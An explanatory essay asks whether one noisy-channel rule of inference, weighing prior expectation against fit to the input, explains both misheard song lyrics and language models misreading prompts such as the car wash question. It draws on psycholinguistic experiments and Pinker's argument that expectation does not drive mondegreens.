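# Mondegreens and misread prompts: whether expectation explains both

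## What mondegreens are, and what it means for a model to misread a prompt

A mondegreen is a misheard phrase, usually a song lyric, that the listener takes for the real words. Many people have heard Jimi Hendrix sing "kiss this guy" in "Purple Haze", where the lyric is "kiss the sky". Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, make errors that look similar. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that when the company Opper AI tested 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

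In both cases, the response fits a different message from the one that arrived and shows no sign of doubt. People disagree about whether the two errors have the same cause. One view is that both come from a single rule of inference, which weighs how probable a message is together with how well it fits the input. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that expectation does not drive mondegreens, because the misheard words are generally less plausible than the real ones. Others trace the models' errors to training, arguing that models detect that a request is unclear but answer it anyway.

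### Lady Mondegreen

The American writer Sylvia Wright coined the word "mondegreen" in *The Death of Lady Mondegreen* (1954), an essay for Harper's Magazine. As a child, she loved a Scottish ballad that her mother read aloud, about enemies who killed the Earl of Murray and "laid him on the green". Wright heard "and Lady Mondegreen" instead, and pictured this second victim down to the lace on her dress and the arrow in her throat. The rest of the ballad never mentions the lady, but this did not bother the child. Pinker's 1994 book on language mistakenly credits both the word and the mishearing to the newspaper columnist Jon Carroll. Merriam-Webster and the Oxford English Dictionary both credit Wright with the coinage, as Columbia Journalism Review's *check your herring* notes.

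The two versions of the line sound almost the same, but the breaks between words fall in different places. English speakers commonly drop the h of "him", so "laid 'im on" can become "Lady Mon-". The vowel of "him" joins "laid", and the m begins a new word that takes in the rest of the line. Surrey Morphology Group's *Eggcorns and mondegreens* uses "the sky" and "this guy" as its illustration. In that pair, the s moves from the front of "sky" to the end of "the", and the remaining k passes easily for a g because English speakers pronounce a k after s without the usual puff of air. Longreads uses the name "oronym" for a string of sound that divides into words in more than one way, and gives the example of Eugene O'Neill winning a "Pullet Surprise". There the boundary between "Pulitzer" and "Prize" disappears and a new one opens in the middle of "Pulitzer".

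Some mondegreens involve no such shift. A listener who hears "exchanging glasses" for "exchanging glances", the mishearing that gives *Strangers in the night, exchanging glasses* (2024) its title, puts every word boundary in the right place and misses only the n. With or without a shift, the listener hears words, however odd, rather than a blur. *Earslips* (Connor, 2009) contrasts mishearings, which turn nonsense into sense, with slips of the tongue, which do the opposite.

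### Why song invites mishearing

*Making myself understood* (Fine and Ginsborg, 2014) describes speech as a nearly continuous signal of about ten speech sounds a second, in which each sound depends partly on its neighbors. Listeners have to work out the divisions between words, which print marks with spaces.

*Comparison of Word Intelligibility in Spoken and Sung Phrases* (Collister and Huron, 2008) measured how much harder words are to recognize when they are sung. Three trained singers recorded 120 words from song lyrics, once sung and once spoken, at the end of a fixed phrase ("I am singing the word..."). Twenty music students then typed the word they heard. They got 3.6% of the spoken words wrong and 26.3% of the sung ones, about seven times as many, even with no instruments playing. Consonants accounted for 294 of the roughly 377 wrong sounds. The most common vowel error was hearing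 "still" for "steel", which fits a general tendency to hear vowels made at the edges of the mouth as if they were made nearer the middle. In an earlier experiment that Collister and Huron review, a soprano's vowels above the F at the top of the treble staff were only half as intelligible as the same vowels a few notes lower.

Johnson, Huron and Collister (2014), in *Music and Lyrics Interactions and their Influence on Recognition of Sung Words*, used much the same method to look for causes. Listeners did worse when a singer stretched one syllable over several notes, when the musical beat fell on the wrong syllable, and when the word was archaic ("gloaming" as against "evening"). The result for archaic words hints at a role for expectation, because the fixed phrase gave no clue to the word and listeners had to rely mostly on its sound and their general familiarity with it. The evidence is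 limited, since the test used seven pairs of words, which differ in sound as well as in familiarity, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept a one-in-ten risk of a false positive.

The band can also make sung words harder to recognize. *Automatic Lyrics Alignment and Transcription in Polyphonic Music* (2019) cites a listening study across twelve genres in which people identified 71.7% of sung words overall. The figure was close to 100% for pop and zero for death metal.

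### What a language model receives

Nothing of this kind happens to a typed prompt. What reaches the model is exactly what the user sent, typing errors included. A program called a tokenizer cuts the characters into tokens, units that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. A common word like "green" will usually make one token. A rare word like "mondegreen", or a misspelled one, tends to come out in several pieces. The procedure is mechanical, and for a given model the same characters normally yield the same tokens. (Some voice assistants transcribe a spoken request first, in which case the model gets whatever words the transcription program settled on.)

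From this sequence, the model computes the probability that each token on its list comes next. The software selects one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. This process doesn't require the model to record how it interpreted the user's request. Many recent models produce working before the answer, and this may restate the request, but the model generates the restatement token by token in the same way.

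"Misread" is therefore a looser term than "misheard". Collister and Huron's students typed the word they had heard, so the error was visible in what they typed. A model that recommends walking to the car wash may be able to repeat the question word for word. Calling its answer a misreading means that the answer suits some other question better than the one the user asked, in this case a question about the best way to cover 50 meters. That is a claim about behavior, and Li and colleagues limit their own claims to behavior too.

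### Four kinds of unclear input

Garbled input is text or speech damaged by typing errors, scrambling, omissions or faulty transcription. "Remind me to call the vat on Monday" is probably about a vet, but a British shopkeeper might mean the people who collect VAT, the sales tax. Ambiguous input allows more than one reading even when it is undamaged. "Write to Sam and Priya's manager" could mean writing to one person or two. An underspecified request has one reading but leaves out something the answer depends on. "Book a table for Friday" doesn't specify the restaurant, the time or the number of guests.

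The car wash question does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Its words are intact and its meaning is plain. It could be called underspecified because the user never mentions that the car must make the trip, but the user's stated goal makes that clear. The only trouble is that the question looks like a far more common one, about whether a short distance is worth driving.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) deliberately created inputs of this kind, clear but familiar, by removing the trick from well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, and the solution is that Friday is the horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is nothing to solve. The models often supplied a trick anyway.

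Such inputs complicate any comparison with mondegreens. A person who mishears a lyric has usually received a poor signal and has good reason to guess at the unclear parts, whereas the model in the car wash case received a perfect signal. If expectation also explains that error, it must be strong enough to override clear evidence.

### What "confident" and "predict" can mean

People often call these errors confident, but the word can mean several things that don't have to occur together. One of them is tone. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces two chatbot replies to a version of the question. In one, the chatbot calls walking "definitely faster and more convenient". In the other, the chatbot begins more cautiously, saying that the question is trickier than it sounds, but still wrongly recommends walking, except for people who have difficulty walking.

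Confidence may also mean a high computed probability. Li and colleagues measured this in seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files, so that researchers can read the probabilities directly. They added the label "Final:" after the prompt and compared the two candidate answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of zero means that the two words are equally probable. On the car wash question, six of the models had average scores between +2.2 and +13.8, which correspond to odds in favor of walking of between nine to one and about a million to one. For the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, the odds were roughly eleven to one in favor of driving. The score compares only these two words, so it doesn't measure how probable a clarifying question would have been if the format had allowed one.

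In a third sense, a model is confident if it does not ask what the user meant. In silent resolution, the model chooses one reading of an unclear input and answers without telling the user that it made a choice. It can do this in any tone and at almost any probability. For example, a model could rate two readings at 55% and 45% and answer the first without mentioning the second.

People can similarly judge their overall accuracy well and still have no doubt about a particular mishearing, such as "Lady Mondegreen". In interviews after the experiment, Collister and Huron's students estimated that they had got 75.1% of the sung words right, close to the true figure of 73.7%, so they had a good general sense of how poorly they heard song. However, nobody asked them how certain they were of each word.

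"Predict" needs similar care. To predict what models do, the psychology of mondegreens has to specify beforehand which inputs a model will misread, in what direction, and when the model will get them right. This step is easy to skip with mondegreens. Expectation seems to explain "kiss this guy", because people kiss other people more often than they kiss the sky, as the Surrey Morphology Group points out. But Wright also lists "the Donzerly Light", from "the dawn's early light" in the American national anthem, and nobody was expecting the word "donzerly". An account that attributes the first to familiarity and the second to sound only after seeing the errors has predicted neither. *Strangers in the night, exchanging glasses* proposes that mondegreens are products of a creative mind more than simple errors. That may well be true, but it has the same problem until somebody can say what the mind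 will create.

Li and colleagues use a stricter test for whether a model recognizes an unstated requirement. "Drive" is the right answer to the car wash question, but a model that always prefers the cautious option will also answer "drive". They therefore wrote two versions of each of 100 scenarios, differing by one small edit (a couch becomes a lamp, for instance) that reverses the right choice. Let p_A be the share of trials in which a model chooses the more demanding action when an unstated requirement calls for it, and p_R the share in which it chooses that action after the edit removes the requirement. The difference, S = p_A − p_R, is 1 for a model that always switches when it should and 0 for a model that ignores the requirement. Ten models from 2025 and 2026 scored between 0.41 and 0.88. Human raters scored 0.87, but this figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used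 the same ratings to choose which scenarios to keep.

All ten models acted on requirements that the edit had removed more often than they missed requirements that applied. If they were just falling for the tempting shortcut, the reverse would be true. Claude Opus 4.6 missed almost none of the requirements that applied, yet chose the demanding action in 18% of the trials where nothing called for it. The models frequently took the shortcut only in scenarios like the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination.

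The claim that models choose the familiar reading is not a prediction until we specify which reading is familiar and how strongly it competes with the prompt's actual wording. Varying distance is one way to measure that strength. When Li and colleagues moved the car wash further away in the prompt, the six open-weight models that had favored walking switched to driving, at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

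## The view that one rule of inference explains both

The noisy-channel account is the theory that people understand language by this single rule of inference, weighing probability together with fit. The name goes back to the engineer Claude Shannon, who in the 1940s worked out the mathematics of sending messages through channels that may corrupt them. Psycholinguists later applied the idea to how people understand what they hear and read. If the account also holds for language models, researchers can predict which familiar reading will compete with a user's words, and how strongly.

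Poliak, Kimura and Gibson (2024), in *Mis-Heard Lyrics*, use "noise" to mean anything that corrupts the intended message, from a singer's odd pronunciation to a listener's lapse of attention. A typed prompt can therefore be noisy, because the user may have sent the wrong characters.

### The formula and its terms

In symbols, the rule is:

P(meant | perceived) ∝ P(perceived | meant) × P(meant)

The left side is the probability that the speaker meant a particular message, given what the comprehender perceived. P(meant) is the prior, the probability of that message before considering the input. P(perceived | meant) is the likelihood, the probability of receiving this input if the speaker did mean that message. This probability is highest when the input and the message match exactly, and it falls as getting from one to the other requires more errors or more unusual ones. How unusual an error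 seems depends on the comprehender's noise model, which is their beliefs about which errors occur and how often. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Bayes' rule, the theorem behind the formula, also divides by the overall probability of the input, but this number is the same for every candidate message, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable.

Poliak and colleagues apply the formula to Sylvia Wright's mishearing. To an American child, "green" was a color and not a word for grass, so laying a dead earl on it made little sense. Enemies who had killed an earl might well have killed a lady too, and Mondegreen could pass for a Scottish name. The prior therefore favored "Lady Mondegreen". The likelihood favored "laid him on the green", the words her mother read, but only slightly, because the two phrases sound so similar. "Laden mounds of green" would have had a lower likelihood than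 either.

Other mondegreens are harder to call probable. Many people hear "all the lonely Starbucks lovers" in Taylor Swift's "Blank Space", where the lyric is "got a long list of ex-lovers". In *All the lonely Starbucks lovers*, a 2014 Language Log post, Liberman concedes that the misheard phrase is less probable than the real one, but still describes perception as Bayesian inference. The song puts a beat on the weak word "of", which makes the real words hard to recognize, and "Starbucks" fits the sound well. Under Bayes' rule, a large enough advantage in likelihood can make up for a low prior. Liberman adds that listeners often follow a plausible beginning too far to turn back, then make whatever sense they can of the rest. This defense is reasonable, but it needs an independent measure of how the line sounds to a listener.

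### Readers who repair printed sentences

The best-known evidence for the account comes from a reading experiment. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, had people read sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and then asked whether the daughter received something or someone. Taken literally, the candle received the daughter, so the answer is no. Participants who answered yes had apparently treated the sentence as a slip for "The mother gave the candle to the daughter". Since the print was legible, they doubted that the writer meant those words, which puts them in much the same position as a language model reading a prompt.

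The formula implies that readers will make such repairs more readily when fewer errors are needed to explain the sentence. "The ball kicked the girl" needs two extra words, "was" and "by", to make sense. Gibson (2016) reports in the lecture slides *Language processing over a noisy channel* that participants kept to the literal meaning 93.4% of the time when the repair took two changes, but only 56.1% when it took one.

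The kind of error also mattered. Among the one-change sentences, participants read 46.0% literally when a word seemed to be missing, as in the candle sentence, and 66.1% when a word seemed to have been added, as in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". Gibson and colleagues had predicted this difference. A writer can drop only one of the few words in the sentence but could mistakenly add any of thousands, so each particular addition is less probable.

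They also changed each side of the formula separately. They dropped, added or swapped words in half of the 60 unrelated sentences that participants also read, to make errors seem more common. Literal readings of the one-change sentences fell from 56.1% to 42.7%. They then raised the share of implausible sentences from one in eight to five in sixteen, to make strange meanings seem more common, and literal readings rose to 72.6%. It is hard to see why more implausible sentences would have led participants to read more literally if they had just been skimming for the gist, although the change may have made them read more carefully.

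The noise model has needed some revision since. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese*, describe a later English study that used sentences such as "The package fell from the floor to the table". Correcting this sentence by deleting and inserting words takes four changes, so under the original model readers should have taken it literally, yet they often understood that the package fell to the floor. Researchers therefore counted the exchange of two words as a single error. They also assumed that exchanges across the main verb are rare, since otherwise readers would repair "The ball kicked the girl" just as often. These changes came after the results they explain, but Zhan and colleagues then tested the revised model on new Mandarin sentences, both written and spoken. Repairs were again least common when they required exchanging words across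 the main verb.

Researchers also disagree about what the answers to such questions measure. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* treats the existence of non-literal answers as firmly established but their source as controversial. Some researchers think readers understand the sentence correctly and go wrong only when working out their answer.

Brain recordings can avoid the question. Gibson's slides describe an experiment in which 24 people read sentences such as "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote". The word "antidote" produced a P600, a late brain response that researchers commonly interpret as a sign of repair, but "hearse" in the same position did not. Both words are wrong, but only "antidote" is similar enough to "anecdote" to pass for a slip. The response occurred while people were still reading.

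In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025) used the account to predict how strongly readers would fall for a kind of nonsensical comparison. Most people at first accept "More people have been to Russia than I have", although it compares a number of people with nothing. The illusion is weaker when "the teacher has" replaces "I have", which earlier theories had not explained. Zhang and colleagues used language models and people's paraphrases and judgments to estimate the prior and the likelihood of the sensible sentences that a reader might take each version for. The combined estimate helped predict how acceptable 494 participants found the sentences, even after controlling for other influences such as the probability of the sentence itself.

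### Listeners choosing among song lyrics

Poliak and colleagues tested the account on mondegreens themselves. They analyzed the responses of 48 Americans who spoke only English. Each heard 32 excerpts, a few seconds long, from little-known songs in a range of genres. After each excerpt, the listener tried to pick the correct transcription from four options. The other three were mondegreens the experimenters had written. For Wright's ballad, the wrong options were "Lady Mondegreen", "ladies mount the green" and "laden mounds of green". Listeners chose correctly 56.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

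The researchers estimated the prior of each transcription by using BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in words hidden from a text, to calculate how unexpected the transcription was. For the likelihood, they converted each transcription into phonetic symbols and counted how many sounds they would have to add, remove or replace to turn it into the true lyric.

Both measures predicted what people chose. Across the 128 transcriptions, the share of listeners who picked a transcription correlated at 0.46 with its log prior and 0.53 with its log likelihood. A statistical model using both predicted the choices better than a model using only one, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. Dropping the prior made the score 8.3 points worse (standard error 4.4), and dropping the likelihood made it 14.2 points worse (standard error 5.2). The first gap is a little under two standard errors,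 so this comparison alone is only moderate evidence that expectation helps predict choices beyond what sound predicts. The estimated effect of the prior in the combined model was more clearly above zero.

The study's design limits what this result can show. Listeners chose from a list instead of coming up with their own mondegreens, and the experimenters' inventions may differ from what people mishear on their own. The likelihood score measured distance from the true lyric, not from what the listener perceived, so the correct answer always got the top score (tied in one case with a mondegreen that had "son" for "sun"). Part of the 0.53 correlation therefore reflects the fact that people often hear correctly.

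The researchers also replaced the prior probability with the reciprocal of surprise, which they measured on a logarithmic scale. If BERT assigns two phrases surprise values of 20 and 40 bits, the first is about a million times as probable as the second, but the reciprocals differ only by a factor of two. The experiment therefore supports the claim that expectation and sound both matter, but it does not show that listeners multiply the two as the formula requires.

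The prior came from a language model, BERT. What BERT had learned from written text helped predict what people would hear in songs, so people and language models appear to share some expectations about which phrases are probable. But BERT only scored the phrases, so the result doesn't show whether a chatbot weighs such expectations against possible errors when it interprets a prompt.

### When a repair is a mistake

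A tool for cleaning up prompts shows how the rule can go wrong. *Multi-stage Prompt Refinement for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Shim, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes using small language models to correct a prompt before the main model answers it. Its example of a corrected typing error is changing "GAM" to "GAN". A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a type of AI system that can generate images. But GAM is also a real term, short for generalized additive model, a statistical method for fitting curves to data.

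Suppose that users mean GAN 20 times as often as GAM, and that each term turns into the other through a typing error 1% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) When "GAM" arrives, the odds that the user meant GAN are:

20 × 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.20

That is a probability of about 17%, so the reader should leave the word alone. Now suppose the reader believes that the error rate is 10%:

20 × 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 2.2

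The probability rises to 69%, and GAN becomes the better guess. The switch happens at an error rate of just under 5%.

If the true error rate is 1%, about 83% of the people who type "GAM" mean it. A reader who assumes 10% and always picks the more probable reading will misread all of them. This reader has the correct prior and applies the formula correctly, so the misreading comes from overestimating noise. An exaggerated prior could have the same effect, but at a 1% error rate it would have to favor GAN by more than 99 to one.

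Shim and colleagues' tests could easily miss this kind of error. To create difficult prompts, they deliberately changed technical terms, for example "BERT" to "VERT" and "GAN" to "GAM", so in these prompts it is always right to change "GAM" back to "GAN". GPT-3.5-turbo, used as the judge, rated the answers to the repaired prompts better than the answers to the originals over 85% of the time. That result doesn't show what would happen to a statistician who typed "GAM" to mean a generalized additive model. Training a repair program on prompts like these would also risk teaching it that rare terms are usually typing errors.

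Even at 69%, there is nearly a one in three chance that the user meant GAM. The formula gives these probabilities, but it doesn't determine whether to answer the likelier reading, mention both or ask. That choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how annoying the question would be. So even if the formula correctly predicts which reading a model will choose, it doesn't explain why the model answers without mentioning the other reading or asking.

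### Who is speaking

People do not apply the same noise model to everyone. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, add beliefs about the speaker to the formula:

P(m | u; Π, Φ, Λ) ∝ P(u | m; Π, Φ) × P(m; Π, Λ)

Here m is the message and u is the utterance. The identity parameter, Π, covers what this kind of speaker tends to mean and which words they use for it. A British speaker, for example, uses "bonnet" for the cover of a car engine, while an American uses it for a hat. The fidelity parameter, Φ, is how reliably the speaker's words match their intended meaning. The knowledge parameter, Λ, is how closely the speaker's messages match what a knowledgeable speaker would mean.

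Low fidelity makes the words weaker evidence. In Wu and Cai's illustration, an utterance comes out close to the usual form for its message with probability Φ, and otherwise as something unrelated. The words favor the literal reading by about 70 to one when Φ is 0.92, but by only about four to one when Φ is 0.18. If the prior favored another reading by ten to one, the literal reading would still be more probable at 0.92, but not at 0.18.

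Several experiments that Wu and Cai review fit this pattern. Listeners repaired sentences like the one about the candle more often when the speaker had a strong foreign accent, but the accent made no difference when a sentence needed two changes. In another study, people followed a speaker's instructions to click on pictures. After naming a series of imaginary characters, the speaker said "click the ferry", which in the local dialect sounds the same as "fairy". The screen showed a ferry and a mermaid, but no fairy. Listeners chose the mermaid more often when the speaker was non-native and had made mistakes earlier. In effect, they misinterpreted a correct instruction because they had come to expect errors.

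People also learn which errors to expect. Readers who had seen a source swap words were more likely to interpret "the oven cleaned the grandmother" as "the grandmother cleaned the oven" than readers who had seen a mixture of errors.

To confidently correct a speaker's words, a listener needs some idea of what the speaker probably meant, as well as a reason to distrust the words. If a speaker seems to know nothing, every message is equally probable, and doubting their words can at most leave the listener undecided. Good information about a speaker can also prevent a misreading. If the person who typed "GAM" is a statistician who discusses both methods equally often, the prior odds favoring GAN over GAM drop from 20 to 1 to even. The probability of GAN is then only 10%, even for a reader who wrongly believes that one term in ten is mistyped. A chatbot starting a conversation with a stranger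 usually lacks this information and has to rely on what users in general mean.

Wu and Cai use their model to organize existing findings and have not yet tested it with new experiments. They chose the parameter values behind their curves for illustration. They discuss language models only as speakers, suggesting that people trust a chatbot's grammar and distrust its facts. Applying the formula to a chatbot interpreting a person is an extension of their work.

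### What the rule predicts for models

If language models interpret prompts as the formula describes, their errors should match four predictions, any of which could turn out to be false.

1. Wrong readings will be close in form to the input and more expected than it. A typed prompt fits its literal reading best, unless the model believes that errors are more common than correct typing. Another reading can therefore win only by having a higher prior. This is stricter than the prediction for songs, where the sound that reaches the ear may genuinely fit the wrong words better.

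2. The more damaged the input, the more the model will rely on expectation. Damage leaves many candidates that fit about equally well, so the prior decides between them.

3. A model that expects errors will repair more. Adding typing errors elsewhere in a prompt should make a model more likely to treat an intact "GAM" as "GAN", just as damaged sentences made Gibson and colleagues' readers less literal. Surrounding it with unusual but correct terms should have the opposite effect.

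4. Rare meanings with common neighbors will suffer most. "GAM" is at risk because a much more common term is one letter away, and an equally rare term with no such neighbor should be safer. The errors should also run mostly in one direction, so that people who type "GAN" rarely get an answer about generalized additive models.

Some models already show signs of this behavior. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reports that they shift toward plausible readings of implausible sentences when they have to do a second task at the same time.

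### Why next-token training makes the idea tempting

The formula was devised for people, but it looks very much like a description of what language models learn to do. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, start from the fact that training rewards a model for predicting how a text continues. They then apply Bayes' rule to that task:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

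From this they predicted that models would drift toward common wording even in tasks with only one right answer. A model's estimate of how well an output fits the input is never perfect, so several candidates remain possible, and the model is more likely to choose a common one.

They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which far stronger models have since replaced. One task was to decode messages in a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the solution was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. For example, it decoded "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". The change from "Annathon" to "Annabeth" looks a lot like a mondegreen, with a familiar name replacing a similar but unfamiliar one. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis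 for Large Language Models*, cite a similar result for counting. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

Errors in the training text are another reason to expect models to learn something like the noisy-channel rule. If someone mistakenly writes "GAM" for "GAN" in an article about generated images, the rest of the article will still be about generated images. To predict the next words well, a model has to treat "GAM" as "GAN" in that context. An ideal predictor would in effect consider every message the writer might have meant and weight each by its probability given the text so far, which is the left side of the noisy-channel formula.

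But the unknown differs between the two formulas. In the noisy-channel account, it is what the user meant, which came before the input and caused it. In McCoy and colleagues' version, it is the text that comes after the input. P(output) measures how common some wording is, which can differ from how often people intend a particular meaning. A model could interpret "GAM" correctly and still write about GANs, because there is more text about GANs to imitate. The user would see the same wrong answer if the model had misread "GAM" as "GAN", but only that error would be a misreading in the sense that applies to mondegreens.

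An ideal predictor would also have learned how often people make typing errors. It would have no reason to estimate a 10% error rate when the true rate was 1%, so next-token training does not by itself explain the overestimate that caused trouble in the GAM example. The overestimate could come from a mismatch between training text and users' prompts, or from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. McCoy and colleagues did not analyze that later stage.

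It is also unknown whether models carry out the calculation. McCoy and colleagues say they do not claim that models compute a prior and a likelihood. Ku and colleagues point out that the probabilities GPT-4 states are systematically inconsistent. For instance, its probabilities for an event and its opposite do not add up to one. People make similar errors, which suggests that neither people nor models follow the rules of probability exactly. Small models trained on controlled tasks can come close to ideal Bayesian prediction, but *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that this does not prove that models do the same for arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

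Some of this uncertainty is harmless. Zhang and colleagues treat the noisy-channel account as a description of the problem comprehenders solve, which leaves open how they solve it and whether they notice the error. Ku and colleagues argue that a Bayesian description can be useful even for a system that only roughly fits it, because the system's departures from the description show what else needs explaining. On that view, the account could predict a model's misreadings even if the model doesn't work the way a person does.

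The account requires a plausible slip that connects the wrong reading to the words on the page. "GAN" and "GAM" are one letter apart. The question about walking to the car wash is much further from any ordinary question about a short trip, since the user would have had to name the wrong destination and also mention washing the car by mistake. A model would need an extremely strong prior or a very loose noise model to misread the question this way. A model that recommends walking may instead have read the question correctly and then reasoned badly about it, in which case the formula does not explain the error.

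## Pinker's view that expectation does not drive mondegreens

The noisy-channel account gives expectation a part in every mishearing, but Pinker uses mondegreens to argue that the part is small. In "The Sounds of Silence", a chapter of *The Language Instinct* (1994), he argues against the top-down theory of speech perception. According to this theory, listeners use what they know about grammar, the world and the speaker to constantly guess what the speaker will say next, so they can get by with a fairly crude analysis of the sound. Pinker objects that people say unpredictable things, and that a listener who depended on guessing would often be lost.

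### The argument in *The Language Instinct*

Pinker grants that context can help listeners. He describes an experiment in which the psychologist George Miller played sentences in background noise and asked people to repeat them. They did best with sensible sentences such as "Furry wildcats fight furious battles", worse with grammatical nonsense ("Furry jewelers create distressed stains") and with related words in the wrong order ("Furry fight furious wildcat battles"), and worst with sentences that had neither grammar nor sense.

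Against this, Pinker proposes a test in which someone picks ten random words from a dictionary, telephones a friend and says them clearly. The friend will probably repeat all ten, although a random list has no grammar, topic or story to guess from. So the sound must be enough for a listener who knows English words and how English sounds combine. Pinker gives no results, but Collister and Huron's students later got 96.4% of the spoken words right with no clue from the surrounding phrase.

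Pinker's other evidence is mondegreens, such as "Lead us not into Penn Station", from the Lord's Prayer, and "It's a happy enchilada, and you think you're gonna drown", where John Prine sings about half an inch of water. He observes that mishearings are "generally less plausible than the intended lyrics". They mostly consist of English words and are sometimes grammatical, but they don't fit common sense. If listeners heard what they expected to hear, their errors would tend to be things that people are likely to say. Pinker concludes that listeners "lock in" to words that match the sound and make passable English, while "plausibility and general expectations are not running the show".

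People often cite Pinker for a different claim, that mondegreens are hard to dislodge. The book's only support for this is a parenthetical anecdote about a student who "stubbornly misheard" the word "Venus" in a Shocking Blue hit as "penis" and wondered why radio stations could play it. Pinker describes no experiment on correction and does not mention whether anybody told the student the real words. His phrase "lock in" refers to how listeners first settle on a reading. Whether they keep that reading after evidence against it arrives is a question for experiments on persistence. The anecdote does fit his main argument, because the student noticed that the lyric was implausible and still kept hearing it.

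### Two machines that relied on expectation

Pinker draws the same lesson from the history of speech recognition. In the 1970s, Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University built HEARSAY, a program that took spoken commands to move chess pieces. Separate subprograms dealt with acoustics, sound patterns, vocabulary, grammar, the rules of chess and strategy in the current game, and together they selected the most likely interpretation. Pinker repeats a story that a general from the defense agency funding the work cleared his throat into the microphone at a demonstration, and the program printed "Pawn to King 4".

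The story may be weaker evidence about people than Pinker suggests. In *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*, Erman and Lesser say the first Hearsay succeeded at its specialized task, but with a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words and a very limited grammar. If such a program has no option for "that was not speech", it has to turn every noise into a chess move, however well it analyzes sound. Its prior probability for a cough is zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it. Human listeners don't have this limitation, because they know that people sometimes clear their throats.

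DragonDictate, a dictation program that Pinker saw demonstrated, is a more useful comparison. It stored each word as a chain of speech sounds, with a probability for each step in the chain. It also gave each word an overall probability based on how common it was and on the speaker's habits. Some versions adjusted this probability for the preceding word, which was the only top-down information the program used. Pinker credits its greater success to this heavier reliance on sound. Even so, the demonstrator had trouble getting it to recognize "word" and "worm", both clearly pronounced, because it repeatedly chose the more common "were".

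This is the noisy-channel rule, with the chain of sounds supplying the likelihood and the word's frequency supplying the prior. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "were" is 1,000 times as common as "worm" and that, by the program's analysis, the sound is 200 times as probable if the speaker said "worm". The program will favor "were" by five to one. A person with the same prior who hears more accurately, and finds the sound a million times as probable under "worm", will favor "worm" by a thousand to one. DragonDictate's mistake is therefore consistent with people using word frequency too. It shows how easily a frequent word can displace a rare one when the sound is analyzed poorly.

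### Absurd mishearings and the ones nobody notices

Pinker lists funny mondegreens, and people collect mishearings because they are funny. A plausible mishearing arouses no suspicion, so a listener can sing it for years without finding out. Suppose only one mishearing in five is less plausible than the real lyric, but people are 20 times as likely to pass those on as the rest. Those would then make up five out of every six mishearings in a collection.

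Some sensible mishearings do get noticed. Connor mentions listeners who hear the Monkees follow "Then I saw her face" with "Now I'm going to leave her" instead of "Now I'm a believer". Others hear Elton John's "Where the dogs of society howl" as "There's a dark cloud inside of the house". In "The Twelve Days of Christmas", the "four calling birds" were once "colly birds", an old term for black birds, and the newer version makes enough sense that it has become the standard lyric. Connor's impression is that mishearings usually make implausible romantic lyrics more mundane, which is nearly the opposite of Pinker's impression. But Connor also relies on collected examples, including "Hot dogs in love in a round world" for "I fought the law and the law won".

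A fair test of whether mondegreens are "generally less plausible" than the real lyrics would need listeners to write down whole songs, and other people to rate the plausibility of every error without knowing which version the singer sang. Until somebody does this, the claim applies only to the mondegreens people have collected. Absurd mishearings are still awkward for the top-down theory, because in each case the listener missed a more sensible reading that was available.

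Another reply is that a phrase can be familiar even when the sentence containing it is absurd. Nobody expects a prayer to mention a railroad terminal, but New Yorkers hear the words "Penn Station" all the time. The hymn line "Gladly the cross I'd bear" puts the object before the verb, which modern English rarely does, while the misheard version, "Gladly the cross-eyed bear", contains the ordinary expression "cross-eyed". "Harold be thy name" at least puts a name in a line about a name, and few people meet the word "hallowed" anywhere else.

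Probability theory has room for this distinction. The prior of a string of words is a product with one factor for each word:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it. A listener struggling to keep up with a song might use only the last word or two, much as some versions of DragonDictate looked one word back. This listener would rely on expectation at every step and could still end up with an absurd sentence. Pinker's argument is evidence against a role for expectations about what a speaker is likely to mean, but mostly not against a role for expectations about which words go together. This distinction is one way to reconcile his argument with Poliak and colleagues' finding that a language model's estimates of each wording's probability helped predict what listeners chose.

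The reply does not cover every case. "Happy" and "enchilada" are familiar words but hardly a familiar pair, and "donzerly" is not a word. But the real lyric can be just as unexpected as the mishearing. Pinker lists "A girl with colitis goes by" as a mishearing of a Beatles line about a girl with "kaleidoscope eyes", and it is not obvious which a listener who doesn't know the song should find more likely.

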